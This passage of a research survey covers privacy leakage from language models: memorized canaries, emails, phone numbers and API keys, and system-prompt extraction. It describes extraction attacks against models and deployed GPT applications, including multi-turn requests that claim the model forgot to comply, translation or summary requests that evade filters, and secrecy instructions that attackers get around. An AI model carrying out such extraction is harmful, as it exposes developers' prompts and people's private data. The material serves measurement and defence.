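To check whether entropy or the number of letters was responsible, the researchers made more strings from all 26 letters but used "a" far more often than the rest, so that the entropy matched that of the smaller alphabets. The results were very similar. A tester would conclude that low-entropy strings leak more if they measured accuracy early in training, and the opposite if they measured it later. Speicher and colleagues warn that common measures of memorization count the early guesses as memorization.

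Speicher's models memorized the most random strings fastest, but random tokens did badly in the Google study. One likely reason for the difference is the total amount of randomness. A letter drawn from 26 has 4.7 bits of entropy, so a 1,024-letter string has about 4,800 bits. A token drawn from Gemma's vocabulary has about 18 bits, so each canary has about 1,080 bits and all 3,000 have about 3.2 million. Gemma also had to learn from hundreds of thousands of ordinary emails at the same time.

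Speicher and colleagues also found that longer random strings took longer to memorize only if the extra length added new randomness. When they made a long string by repeating a short one, only the length of the short one mattered. A password repeated five times in one document therefore counts as the same length as a password that appears once.

Another experiment trained models on one random string after another. The models forgot earlier strings as they learned new ones, but with each additional string they forgot less and memorized the next one faster. This fits the finding that extra codes in the training data can make other codes easier to recover, although here the strings came one at a time.

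### Leakage through text the model writes

A company that doesn't want to release a model trained on private emails might use it to write artificial ones and release those instead. A planted text can leak this way only if it affects what the model writes on its own. Text that is too strange may never do so, even if the model has memorized it.

Mitchell and colleagues tested canaries with an ordinary beginning and an unusual ending, a design Meeus and colleagues had proposed in *The Canary's Echo* (2025). The ordinary beginning makes the model more likely to write something similar, and the unusual ending makes the canary's influence easier to recognize. In their experiments, endings of moderately high perplexity worked well. Their attack counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in the artificial text and checks whether the canary's own pairs are unusually common.

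Mitchell and colleagues used a more sensitive attack. They had the fine-tuned model write 100,000 emails, fine-tuned a fresh copy of Gemma on those emails alone, and ran the membership attack on the copy. This can pick up many influences that are spread across the whole collection and too small to see in any single email. The table gives the share of planted texts they identified while wrongly flagging 1% of the unseen ones, so random guessing would score 1%.

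| Planted text | 3 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Real email | not tested | 12.3% |
| Real beginning, unusual ending | 2.1% | 17.2% |
| Temperature 0.8 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| Temperature 1 | 2.8% | 18.0% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 2.7% | 20.8% |
| Temperature 2 | 2.4% | 32.7% |
| Temperature 2.5 | 1.8% | 28.4% |
| Temperature 3 | 1.8% | 24.3% |
| Random tokens | not tested | 2.4% |

Detection was best at temperature 2 with ten copies, but with three copies the more ordinary emails were detected slightly more often. The rates in the three-copy column are close to chance, but the same pattern appears at a 10% false-alarm rate. The attack then identified about 17% of the texts sampled at temperatures from 0.8 to 1.5, and 13% of those sampled at 2.5 and 3. The level of strangeness that is easiest to detect therefore depends on repetition as well as capacity.

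The mixed design did rank first when Mitchell and colleagues used the pair-counting attack, but the attack identified only 1.8% of those canaries at the same 1% false-alarm rate. For most kinds of text, it also scored hardly any better with 10 copies than with 3, so some of the differences between kinds are probably noise. Meeus and colleagues had used several collections of artificial text per test, which makes the attack stronger. Even so, the advantage of an ordinary beginning with an unusual ending seems to depend on the attack.

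Reconstruction also worked from the artificial emails, and best on canaries sampled at temperature 0.8. Releasing only the model's writing, not the model itself, made both attacks much harder but did not stop them.

### Unusual text in a prompt

When a secret is in the prompt, the model hasn't been trained on it, so training cannot explain why surprising text leaks more easily. In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reveal that a particular text is in their context. They gave each model a prompt with 20 examples of a task, such as sentences labelled as subjective or objective, and tossed a coin to decide whether to replace one example with a canary. They then asked the model a question and tried to tell from its answer whether the canary was in the prompt. An accuracy of 50% means nothing leaked, and 100% means the answers always revealed whether the canary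 was there.

The canaries were strings of 64 random hexadecimal characters, sequences of 16 rare words and word fragments, or false statements such as "The sun rises in the west." Most combinations of canary and question worked well on GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-72B, but results varied more on Llama 3.3 70B. The random characters gave the most consistent results. The most effective question repeated the canary and asked for its label.

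A random string may do well here because nothing else in the prompt resembles it, and the model can't have learned it elsewhere. This has little to do with whether the model would write such a string unprompted. The model can also copy from the context without having memorized anything, so the low extraction rates for random tokens in the Google study don't apply to a random password in a prompt.

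Accuracy fell when Choi and colleagues asked the models to find an out-of-place string without telling them what it was, so a canary's strangeness did not make it easy to find for a tester who didn't already have it. Smaller models did badly even when the question included the canary. With the protective noise turned off in one privacy method, accuracy was 50% for Llama 3.1 8B and 61% for Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers attribute this to the small models being worse at following instructions, so a low score may mean only that the model could not carry out the test.

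They also tested a defence in which a second model, GPT-5, checked every answer and blocked any that revealed the examples. This stopped an attack that demanded the full examples, reducing its accuracy to about 50%. The question about the canary's label still revealed the canary's presence every time, because the answer was a single ordinary label and contained no secret text for the checker to catch.

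## Personal details and credentials memorized from real training data

When researchers plant a secret in training data, they choose how many copies to include and what text surrounds it, but nobody controls this for real secrets. An email address may appear in one message or in ten thousand signatures, and a model that was never trained on it may still generate it by guessing from the owner's name. To compare how easily different kinds of real secrets leak, we have to account for both repetition and guessing.

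### Biographies with a known number of copies

Wei and colleagues trained each of their Hubble models in two versions, one with planted texts and one without. The planted texts included invented biographies, and the researchers controlled how often each one appeared. Most of the biographies followed a single template, which gave a name, nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and UUID (a long random identifier that software uses to label records), in that order. The researchers chose names, birthplaces and universities to suit the nationality, and drew the dates, email addresses and UUIDs at random.

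The researchers randomly assigned each biography to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. All the details in a biography therefore had the same number of copies, which is rare in real data.

They then tried to recover one detail at a time, assuming the attacker had either the whole biography apart from that detail, only the text before it, only the name and nationality, or only the name. In some tests the model had to write the detail. In others, the researchers compared the probability the model assigned to the true value with the probabilities it assigned to several wrong ones, using 10 options for most details and 15 for email addresses.

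With the most context, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was almost always right about biographies that had appeared just 16 times. It was much less accurate when the attacker had only the name. A likely reason is that training makes a detail more probable after the exact words that precede it, and a prompt with only a name omits most of those words.

Another of their experiments fits this explanation. When they trained a model on differently worded versions of each biography instead of exact copies, the name alone worked better for retrieving the details, at least for the 8-billion-parameter model and for biographies with many copies. So a stranger may find it easier to get a person's details from a model by name if many web pages give them in different words than if every page copied the same text.

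### Details of the same person leaked differently

When the attacker had only the name and nationality, details late in the biography were generally harder to recover than early ones. In *LLM-PBE*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2024) had already reported a related effect, that private text at the beginning of a sentence was at particular risk. Their toolkit tests models for leaks of Enron's emails, legal documents, medical literature and code. They also found that larger models tended to leak training data more easily.

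They also found that newer models seemed to leak less of their training data than older ones. The reason is unclear for commercial chatbots, which might leak less because they memorized less or because their developers trained them to refuse.

Position complicates any comparison of how easily different kinds of real secrets leak, because each kind tends to appear in a particular part of a text. Phone numbers often come at the end of an email and names at the start, so a difference in how often they leak may be due to their position rather than the kind of information.

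Two details in the Hubble biographies didn't follow the general decline, even though both came late. One was the email address, which was easy to recover in every test. For biographies with many copies in the training data, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens picked the right address 86% of the time, even though the wrong options shared most of their characters with it.

The other exception was the UUID. The model had clearly memorized it, since it could write the UUID when given all the preceding text and could pick it out from a list. But given only the name, the model could not write the UUID and instead continued with a generic statement about the person.

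The model was worst at identifying occupations, although they are ordinary words. When the attacker had only the name and nationality, the model picked the right occupation less than half the time, even with many copies of the biography. It was nearly perfect on other details, including random strings.

The model versions trained without biographies showed which answers a model can guess. They could often name a person's nationality from the name alone, because names and nationalities go together in ordinary text. A tester who had only the version trained with biographies might have counted these answers as leaks. Birthplaces and universities can also be partly guessed from a name, but a random UUID cannot.

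Wei and colleagues also inserted chat logs in which invented users talked about themselves without stating their full profile. The model was close to chance at choosing the right profile from ten when given a username, but it chose the right username up to 34% of the time when given a profile, where chance is 10%. Details that can only be inferred from the training data can therefore leak too, but much less reliably than details written out in it.

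### Guessing an email address

Suppose Anna Keller works for a company called Northwind. Anyone who has seen a few business email addresses might guess that hers is anna.keller@northwind.com, and a language model might make the same guess. Even if that address is in the training data, a tester can't tell from the output alone whether the model memorized it.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of each secret the prompt already contained:

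overlap = length of the longest run of characters that the secret shares with the prompt / length of the secret

They ignored capitals, spaces and punctuation. For an email address, they scored the parts before and after the @ separately, dropped endings such as ".com", and averaged the two scores, weighted by length. If a prompt contains both "Anna Keller" and "Northwind", the overlap is 1. If it contains her name but shares only two consecutive letters with "northwind", the overlap is (10 + 2) / 19, or 0.63.

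One study tested three multilingual models on real email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages, prompting each model with the 100 tokens that came before the secret in the training data. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, produced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. On these figures alone, email addresses leak almost five times as often as phone numbers.

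The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses the model produced and 0.50 for those it missed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. In many of the successful cases, the prompt contained a fax number or a neighbouring extension that differed from the phone number by only a digit or two. When the overlap was below 0.5, the model produced almost none of the email addresses or phone numbers.

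A model can memorize an address that is also easy to guess, so low overlap alone doesn't prove that the other cases were guesses. Luo and colleagues therefore ran the same test on 16,826 examples with email addresses that were not in the training data. At the same overlap, the models recovered these addresses about as often as the ones they had trained on. This is much stronger evidence of guessing, because the models could not have memorized the unseen addresses.

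They also tried prompts that gave a person's name and sometimes one other contact detail. Across six wordings, the largest model produced 172 correct email addresses, of which 143 were Gmail addresses, mostly built from the person's name. It produced only 12 correct phone numbers, and each time the prompt had included an email address containing the digits.

Other studies have used different controls and found more memorization. *Leak It* (2026) took 300 training documents that contained an email address, gave the model the text before the address and sampled 32 continuations for each. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model produced the right address at least once for 26.7% of the documents. *Leak It* then repeated the test with text from a different document and excluded every address that the model still produced, which left 64 addresses, or 21.3%.

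The control removes addresses that the model writes in any context, such as a common support address. It doesn't remove an address like Anna Keller's, because the text from the wrong document wouldn't contain her name, so some of the 64 may still be good guesses.

A better control for guessing is to test the model on unseen emails from the same company, where people's addresses follow the same pattern. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) reports such a test on a diffusion language model, which fills in missing text in any order instead of writing from left to right. After fine-tuning on Enron emails, the model recovered up to 6.33% of the email addresses in emails it had trained on, compared with 0.11% in unseen ones. For phone numbers, the figures were 4.56% and 0.05%, so guessing explains very little of either kind of leakage.

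These results are compatible with those of Luo and colleagues, who tested models pretrained on web text rather than fine-tuned on one company's mail. They also averaged across secrets regardless of how often each occurred, which could hide a small group of heavily repeated secrets that the models did memorize.

### Email addresses and phone numbers at equal repetition

In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) tested seven models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text that includes Enron's emails. The largest model was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. They searched the models' output for 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers from the Enron part of the training data.

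Most of what the models wrote was invented. In one set-up, GPT-Neo 1.3B wrote an average of 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses per run of 5,000 prompts, but only 27 were real Enron addresses. Of 939 strings that looked like phone numbers, 15 were real. Some of the others may have been real details from elsewhere in the Pile, but the researchers did not check. Still, counting every string with the right format would have made the leak look about 60 times larger.

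Across all runs, the models produced 1,843 real email addresses and 1,091 real phone numbers. The data contained about three times as many email addresses as phone numbers, so the models leaked a smaller share of the email addresses (2.1%) than of the phone numbers (4.0%). The next table groups both types by number of copies.

| Copies in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
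|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 14–49 (phones: 14–45) | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| 50 or more (phones: 46 or more) | 26.9% | 26.3% |

How often a secret is repeated in the training data affects leakage far more than what kind of secret it is. An email address with at least 50 copies was about 160 times as likely to leak as one with a single copy. With that many copies, email addresses and phone numbers were equally likely to leak.

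With fewer copies, phone numbers leaked more, but part of this may be luck. The recovery rates hardly change between one copy and five, as we would expect if the models were guessing. Phone numbers in an office often share all but their last four digits. If the office uses 3,000 of the 10,000 possible endings, a model that has memorized the shared digits and guesses the rest at random will produce somebody's real number about 30% of the time.

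We can roughly correct for guessing by treating the leak rate at up to five copies as the guessing rate, which is about 0.3% for email addresses and 1.5% for phone numbers. In the group with between 14 and about 50 copies, subtracting it leaves 2.2% for email addresses and 4.9% for phone numbers, so phone numbers still leaked about twice as often. However, the true guessing rate could be higher for numbers with more copies, since a model trained on many copies of a company's main number will also predict its first digits well. The remaining difference is weak evidence that phone numbers are easier to memorize.

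The prompt also affected phone numbers more than email addresses. With GPT-J, a blank email header produced an average of 374 real email addresses per run, and the opening words of real training emails produced 413. For phone numbers, the averages were 76 and 180. An attacker who knows nothing about the training data would therefore extract about five times as many email addresses as phone numbers, while one who has some of the text would extract little more than twice as many.

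Model size can also affect how email addresses and phone numbers compare. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), two small diffusion models leaked a few email addresses but no phone numbers. A gap could also come from the data source, because the test set in *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) takes its email addresses from Enron and its phone numbers from general web pages.

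### Keys in source code

Programs often need a key to use an online service such as a map or a payment system. Programmers are supposed to store these keys separately, but many paste them into their code and publish it. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey that found exposed credentials in more than 100,000 repositories on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Models that help people write code train on such repositories.

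A typical key has a fixed prefix that identifies the service, followed by a random remainder. A test key for the payment company Stripe, for example, ends in 24 random letters and digits. With 62 possible characters in each position, the remainder has about 143 bits of entropy, so nobody will guess a particular key by chance. If a model writes a real key that wasn't in its prompt, it must have memorized that key. A real key in a model's output is therefore much clearer evidence of memorization than an email address.

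A key's prefix indicates that a key comes next and which service it belongs to. Thousands of keys share that prefix, so the model at first needs other clues, such as the surrounding code, to recall a particular one. The rest of the key is random, which makes it impossible to guess. But because it is random, usually only one memorized key fits once the model has written a few of those characters.

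In *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested StarCoder2-15B, a model for writing code, on published code files containing six kinds of key. They cut each file off just after the key's prefix and had the model complete the key. For real Google keys, the first five or so tokens often had low probabilities, but by the tenth token all the probabilities were above 90%. For invented keys, the probabilities stayed scattered.

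The researchers classed a key as real if the service accepted it, or if they found it on GitHub and it was not just an example from the documentation. They used 400 prompts for each of the six kinds compared in the table.

| Kind of key | Random characters | Code files found | Real keys in the verified set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google API key | 35 | 15,123 | 100 |
| Google OAuth client ID | 44 | 8,777 | 11 |
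| Stripe test secret key | 24 | 569 | 100 |
| Slack webhook address | 44–46 | 345 | 0 |
| Tencent Cloud secret ID | 32 | 277 | 100 |
| Alibaba Cloud access key ID | 20 | 262 | 0 |

The three results of 100 look like the researchers' limit, so the table can't rank those three kinds. But the differences between them and the others are large, and neither length nor popularity explains them. Alibaba keys have the shortest remainder, yet the model produced no real ones. Google client IDs were in more than 30 times as many files as Tencent IDs, but the model produced far fewer real Google IDs.

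Repetition is still a possible explanation, because a type of key can appear in many files even if no single key is repeated often. A model has little chance of memorizing client IDs that thousands of programmers each publish once, but it may easily memorize a Tencent ID that hundreds of programmers copy from the same tutorial. The number of files doesn't distinguish these cases, so the table doesn't prove that some key formats are inherently easier to memorize.

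The kinds of credentials also differ in how much harm a leak can do. A client ID or access key ID works more like a username than a password, and a Stripe test key only gives access to a testing environment.

### Invented keys

A model learns the format of a key much more easily than it memorizes any particular key, since every training example has the same prefix, length and character set. When the surrounding code calls for a key and the model hasn't memorized one that fits, the most likely continuation is still a string in that format, so code models write many convincing keys that never existed.

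For this reason, counts of leaked keys can mean very different things. According to Nie and colleagues, an earlier study by Huang and colleagues, *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, got the coding assistant GitHub Copilot to write 2,702 hard-coded credentials and Amazon's CodeWhisperer to write 129. These counts don't measure how many of the credentials would have opened an account.

In their own experiments, Nie and colleagues blocked every token that would have broken the key's format and stopped the model at the correct length, so every output had a valid format whether or not the model had memorized anything. They then compared three ways of generating keys, using five code models and 1,200 files kept out of the earlier analysis.

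| Method | Outputs classed as plausible | Real keys found |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' method | 11.0% | 230 |
| Beam search, which keeps the five most likely partial keys at each step | 23.6% | 845 |
| Nie and colleagues' method, which favours tokens typical of real keys | 44.7% | 1,076 |

The total of 1,076 includes keys that the researchers found on GitHub but the service may have cancelled long ago, so it is a good measure of memorization but too high as a count of working keys. The same models seem to leak almost five times as many keys under the last method as under the first.

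Invented keys are often recognizable because they aren't random enough. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a known set of keys, so they knew which of its outputs were wrong. Many of the wrong ones contained repetitive stretches, but in 500 real keys from five services, no four-character sequence occurred more than twice in the same key. For four of the services, none occurred more than once.

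The researchers also measured the entropy of every run of eight characters, based on how often each character occurs in it. The run "abababab" has 1 bit, and eight different characters have 3 bits, the maximum. They rejected any key containing a run below a cut-off, which was between 1.2 and 1.9 bits for each of the five services. This removes keys in which the model got stuck repeating characters, but an invented key that looks random will pass.

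Nie and colleagues also noticed that real keys usually consisted of tokens several characters long, while invented ones often came out one character at a time. A model that recalls a key probably repeats the tokens from its training data, but nothing favors a particular long token when the model invents a key.

An attacker may not need any of these signs. As Hayes and colleagues point out, many kinds of secret can be checked elsewhere, so extracting one after several attempts can be as damaging as extracting it on the first try. Someone with a list of candidate keys can try them on the service, at least until it blocks them. It is harder to check whether a plausible home address belongs to a particular person.

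Nie and colleagues needed the token probabilities, which commercial systems usually hide. Zhao and colleagues recovered credentials from three deployed systems, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, using only the text the systems returned. Hiding the probabilities is therefore not enough to protect memorized keys. Unlike a date of birth, however, a key can be cancelled once the company learns of the leak.

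### Which differences remain

The Hubble biographies provide the clearest comparison between kinds of secret, because the details were repeated equally often and the researchers could check for guessing. Email addresses were easier to recover than occupations from the same biographies, and UUIDs needed more context than email addresses. But the template never changed, so each kind of detail always appeared in the same position with the same wording around it. Researchers could test whether the email address itself was easy to memorize, or just the sentence that contained it, by shuffling the order of the sentences.

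Studies disagree on whether email addresses or phone numbers leak more. Email addresses leak more in Luo and colleagues' raw figures, but almost all of that leakage disappears when the prompt reveals less. In the Enron data, phone numbers leaked more than email addresses at low and moderate repetition, and the two leaked about equally at high repetition. The fine-tuned diffusion model leaked slightly more email addresses than phone numbers. There is no good reason to expect either kind to leak more in general.

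API keys differ from personal details mainly in being harder for a model to guess. The random part of a key rules out lucky matches, so the real keys that Nie and colleagues found are all evidence of memorization, whereas a correct email address may be a guess. This doesn't mean that models memorize keys more often than personal details.

There is less evidence about secrets without a recognizable format. A program can search a huge corpus for email addresses or the prefix of a Stripe key, but a postal address takes many forms and a password can be almost any string. Passwords that people choose are also harder to study than API keys because several people may choose the same one. Shared names caused a similar problem in Szep and colleagues' test on hospital reports.

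Government numbers have a fixed format, but few real ones are available for research beyond the handful in Carlini and colleagues' Enron test. Because of their format, they probably behave somewhat like API keys, but they are much easier to guess. A nine-digit number has at most 30 bits of entropy, compared with 143 for the random part of a Stripe key.

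## System prompts

Unlike the secrets a model memorizes in training, a system prompt is in the model's context every time it replies. For example, the system prompt for a hotel chain's booking assistant might give the model a role (a polite receptionist), rules (no refunds above 50 euros), descriptions of tools (how to look up a reservation) and background knowledge (the cancellation policy).

A system prompt can run to hundreds or thousands of words, mostly in ordinary sentences, so a filter can't recognize it by its format as it might recognize a card number. And while a card number is worthless if its digits are changed, a competitor who learns the prompt's rules in other words can still copy the assistant.

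A model can also hold a long conversation without using a wifi password, but it has to follow its system prompt in every reply, so its behavior can reveal the instructions. If the assistant offers unhappy guests 50 euros and never more, a patient guest can work out the rule without seeing it. Themes from hidden text can even appear in the stories a model writes.

### Scoring a leaked prompt

Suppose the hotel's whole system prompt is "You help hotel guests with their bookings. Never offer refunds above 50 euros." An exact match requires the output to be identical to the prompt, while a substring match requires only that the output contain it. ROUGE-L recall, a common measure of word overlap, finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. It then divides the number of words in that series by the number in the prompt, which is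 13 here.

| Output | Exact match | Substring match | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Here it is:" and then the full prompt | No | Yes | 13/13 = 1.00 |
| The full prompt, but with "500" instead of "50" | No | No | 12/13 = 0.92 |
| "I handle reservations for people staying at the hotel, and can refund 50 euros at most." | No | No | 3/13 = 0.23 |

A test with a threshold of 0.90 would count the second output as a leak, even though it gets the refund limit wrong, and would pass the third as safe, even though it reveals everything useful. The third output's score is close to those of harmless conversations. In *The Model's Tell*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured an average ROUGE-L recall of 0.18 when Llama 3.1 8B answered ordinary questions, and 0.53 when it answered extraction attempts.

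Semantic similarity is meant to catch paraphrases. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the tester compares the lists. The third output should score much higher on this measure, but the second may also score highly, since "50" and "500" appear in otherwise identical sentences. Other testers use a second model to grade how much of the prompt an output reveals.

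The similarity threshold for counting a leak can change which model appears to leak the most. Li and colleagues took system prompts from a public collection, tried eight extraction requests on each and kept the best result. They scored similarity from 0 to 100 by counting the single-character edits needed to turn the output into the prompt. A score above 90 allows small errors, while one above 99.9 means a nearly perfect copy.

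| Model | Prompts leaked, similarity above 90 | Prompts leaked, similarity above 99.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 83.0% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4 | 80.7% | 38.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 74.0% | 50.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 73.7% | 43.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.0% | 18.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 56.7% | 22.7% |

Llama 2 70B leaked the most prompts at the lower threshold, but Vicuna 13B leaked the most near-perfect copies. Within each family the larger model leaked more, although the two Vicuna models leaked almost equally often at the lower threshold. Li and colleagues suggest this is because larger models are better at following instructions, including an attacker's. Larger models also leak more memorized secrets, probably because they memorize more.

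These models are old. The prompts were also public, so some may have been in the training data, and a model may repeat a prompt more easily if it has memorized it. Tests on working products avoid at least the memorization problem when the developer wrote a new prompt and kept it private.

### Leaks from working applications

In late 2023, OpenAI began letting customers build their own versions of ChatGPT, called custom GPTs, by writing instructions and uploading files. *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023) reported that extraction requests exposed almost the entire system prompt of most of the GPTs tested, along with the uploaded files.

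Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) ran a larger survey, *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*. Their abstract describes 14,904 custom GPTs and reports that 92.20% were vulnerable to system prompt leakage, but their introduction gives 92.90%. The results for the nine categories in OpenAI's store total 4,318 leaks among about 4,650 GPTs, which supports 92.90% but means the rate is based on about a third of the 14,904.

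The type of application made little difference, with rates ranging from 88.5% for image generation to 95.3% for programming. The researchers recorded each result as a yes or no, so their rates don't distinguish a complete copy from a partial one.

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results beyond OpenAI's store. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, they tested 200 applications on each of six platforms, run by OpenAI, Quora, ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They sent each request ten times. In total, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked, and the rate on each platform was between 81.0% and 93.5%.

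The true prompts were private, so the researchers asked developers to confirm the leaks where they could. Otherwise, they required at least seven of the ten replies to agree in meaning and two people to judge that the text was a real system prompt. This check should exclude most random inventions, but it is weaker than comparing the text with the original, since a model could consistently describe its role from public details.

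They also sorted the contents of the leaked prompts:

| Content | Share of leaked prompts |
|---|---|
| Task description and operating rules | 100% |
| Workflow details, such as how the application calls its tools | 5.1% |
| Content from private documents | 4.7% |
| The developer's name, email address, phone number or home address | 2.9% |
| API keys, private service addresses and other access secrets | 1.6% |
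| Internal rules for resisting attacks | 0.8% |

These shares describe what developers put in their prompts, not how often each kind of content leaks. API keys are near the bottom of the table because few developers include them. One popular travel planner's prompt did contain a key, and anyone who extracted the prompt could have used the developer's account with a map service.

### Instructions and documents in the same prompt

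A tester has to put different kinds of content in the same prompt to compare them fairly. Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) did this in *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*. Each prompt contained the same instructions for answering questions, plus two documents of about 100 words on news, finance, law or medicine. The tester asked a question about the documents and added a request for the hidden text. In the next message, the tester claimed that the model had forgotten to comply and repeated the request.

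The researchers counted a leak when ROUGE-L recall reached 0.90 for the instructions, the documents or both. Across ten models, the leak rate was 17.7% after the first message and 86.2% after the second. GPT-4's rate rose from 1.6% to 99.9%, so a test that stopped after one message would have made it look like the safest model by far.

Their results by type of content give separate figures for documents only, instructions only and both. Adding the cases where both leaked gives the total for each:

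| Models and message | Documents leaked | Instructions leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial models, first message | 13.4% | 10.4% |
| Open models, first message | 15.8% | 5.6% |
| Commercial models, second message | 73.2% | 79.3% |
| Open models, second message | 80.3% | 77.5% |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that documents are more likely to leak than instructions. This is true in three of the four rows, but after the second message, the commercial models leaked instructions more often than documents. The clearest difference, for open models after the first message, may be partly an effect of the scoring. When the researchers checked a small sample by hand, only 64% of the first-message outputs that ROUGE-L had flagged were real leaks, compared with 96% after the second. A model may have good reason to repeat much of a short document when answering a question about it.

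For some models, the leak rate depended heavily on the subject of the documents. After the second message, Gemini Pro leaked in 96.5% of the news conversations but only 3.0% of the medical ones. For Claude 2.1, the rates were 91.5% and 39.0%. GPT-4 leaked at least 99.5% of the time on every subject. Since the instructions never changed, the question and documents must have caused the difference. Perhaps training had made Gemini and Claude less likely to leak text that looked medical, but the experiment did not test this.

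### Asking for meaning instead of words

An attacker who wants only the substance of a prompt can ask for a translation or summary of it. This is semantic leakage, as opposed to verbatim leakage, in which the model reproduces the prompt word for word. Simple filters often miss semantic leakage because they search the output for stretches of the original wording. Li and colleagues point out that a translated prompt gets past a filter that looks for five matching words in a row.

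Zhang and colleagues studied this difference with LeakGauge, a detector that assesses a request before the model answers it. It adds a short text after the user's message and reads the probability the model assigns to each token of that text. A very small neural network turns those probabilities into a risk score. Depending on the version, the added text is either the beginning of the secret prompt or a general statement that the model is about to reveal its system prompt.

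They trained both versions on verbatim attacks and tested them on semantic ones, with new attacks and new system prompts. They measured the chance that a random attack would get a higher risk score than a random harmless question, so guessing would give 0.5. Across eleven models, the version with the secret's own words averaged 0.829 and the general version 0.939. When they trained on semantic attacks instead, the figures were 0.880 and 0.995.

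So a model about to reveal a prompt's meaning may show little sign of repeating the prompt's exact words. A test with prompts in other languages supports this. When the researchers translated the system prompts into Japanese but kept the added text in English, the version based on the secret's wording fell to 0.647 on Llama 3.1 8B, while the general version scored 0.983.

These figures measure how well LeakGauge recognizes attacks. They don't show whether semantic attacks succeed more often than verbatim ones.

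### Why telling the model to keep quiet often fails

The simplest protection is an instruction in the system prompt not to reveal the secret. This should make the secret more salient to the model, but evidence that the instruction helps is mixed.

Li and colleagues added five such instructions to GPT-4's system prompts, one at a time. Without them, 80.7% of the prompts leaked with a similarity above 90. With any one of them, the rate was between 79.3% and 80.7%. The instruction that called the text top secret made no difference at that threshold.

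About 52% of the leaking applications in Yang and colleagues' survey, or about 553, had a protective instruction. Only 136 applications did not leak, so even if all of them had a protective instruction, 80% of the protected applications still leaked. This limits how much the instructions can have helped, but the 52% figure alone doesn't prove they were useless, because it leaves out the applications that didn't leak.

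Agarwal and colleagues had more success with a protective instruction. Of the defences they tried separately on commercial models, it was the most effective against the second message. That message relied on the claim that the model had disobeyed its instructions, and an explicit rule against disclosure may make the claim less convincing.

Developers try to make rules in a system prompt more reliable by training language models to follow an instruction hierarchy. They give the model examples in which a user's request conflicts with the system prompt, and reward it for following the system prompt. If a hotel's system prompt forbids refunds above 50 euros, for example, a guest should not be able to cancel the rule by announcing a new one. Developers also train the model to rank the user's request above instructions in a web page or retrieved document.

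This training helps only if the model recognizes a conflict. If the system prompt doesn't mention secrecy, the model has no instruction to put above the user's request. Even with such an instruction, an attacker can disguise the request as a harmless task, such as correcting the spelling in the earlier text or converting it to another format. The model's ranking of instructions is also only a learned tendency. The system prompt and the user's message enter the model as one sequence of tokens, and no separate program stops the model from copying the first part.

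Yang and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. They tested three small open models and measured

attention to the protective instruction / (attention to the protective instruction + attention to the attacker's request)

The ratio tended to be lower when an attack succeeded, already at the first token of the reply. They call this attention drift.

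A model computes attention by scoring the earlier tokens, raising e to the power of each score, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A token that scores one point higher than another therefore gets about 2.7 times as much attention. In successful attacks, tokens in the attacker's request had slightly higher scores on average, and more of them had positive scores (8.7% versus 5.8% in one model). The calculation turned these small differences in scores into a large difference in attention.

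However, the model's tendency to comply may cause the low attention to the rule, rather than the reverse. The request also comes after the rule in the text, which could itself affect attention. To counteract the drift, the researchers trained a short list of numbers and inserted it after the protective instruction. This reduced leakage, but they had trained the list both to raise attention to the rule and to produce refusals, so the reduction doesn't prove that low attention caused the leaks.

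### Protecting the whole prompt

Other defences change the prompt, check the user's requests or check the model's replies. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them on four small or older open models. The results below are for Qwen2.5 against an automated attack that uses stand-in models to search for effective requests. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is safer.

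| Defence | Exact match | Substring match | ROUGE-L | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Protective instructions before and after the user's message | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Filter that removes leaked text from replies | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| PromptKeeper, which rewrites suspicious replies | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| AdvGuard, which blocks suspicious requests | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

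By exact match, the filter stopped almost nine in ten leaks, but the replies still contained much of the prompt's wording and meaning. The last two columns are therefore more relevant to a developer worried about copying.

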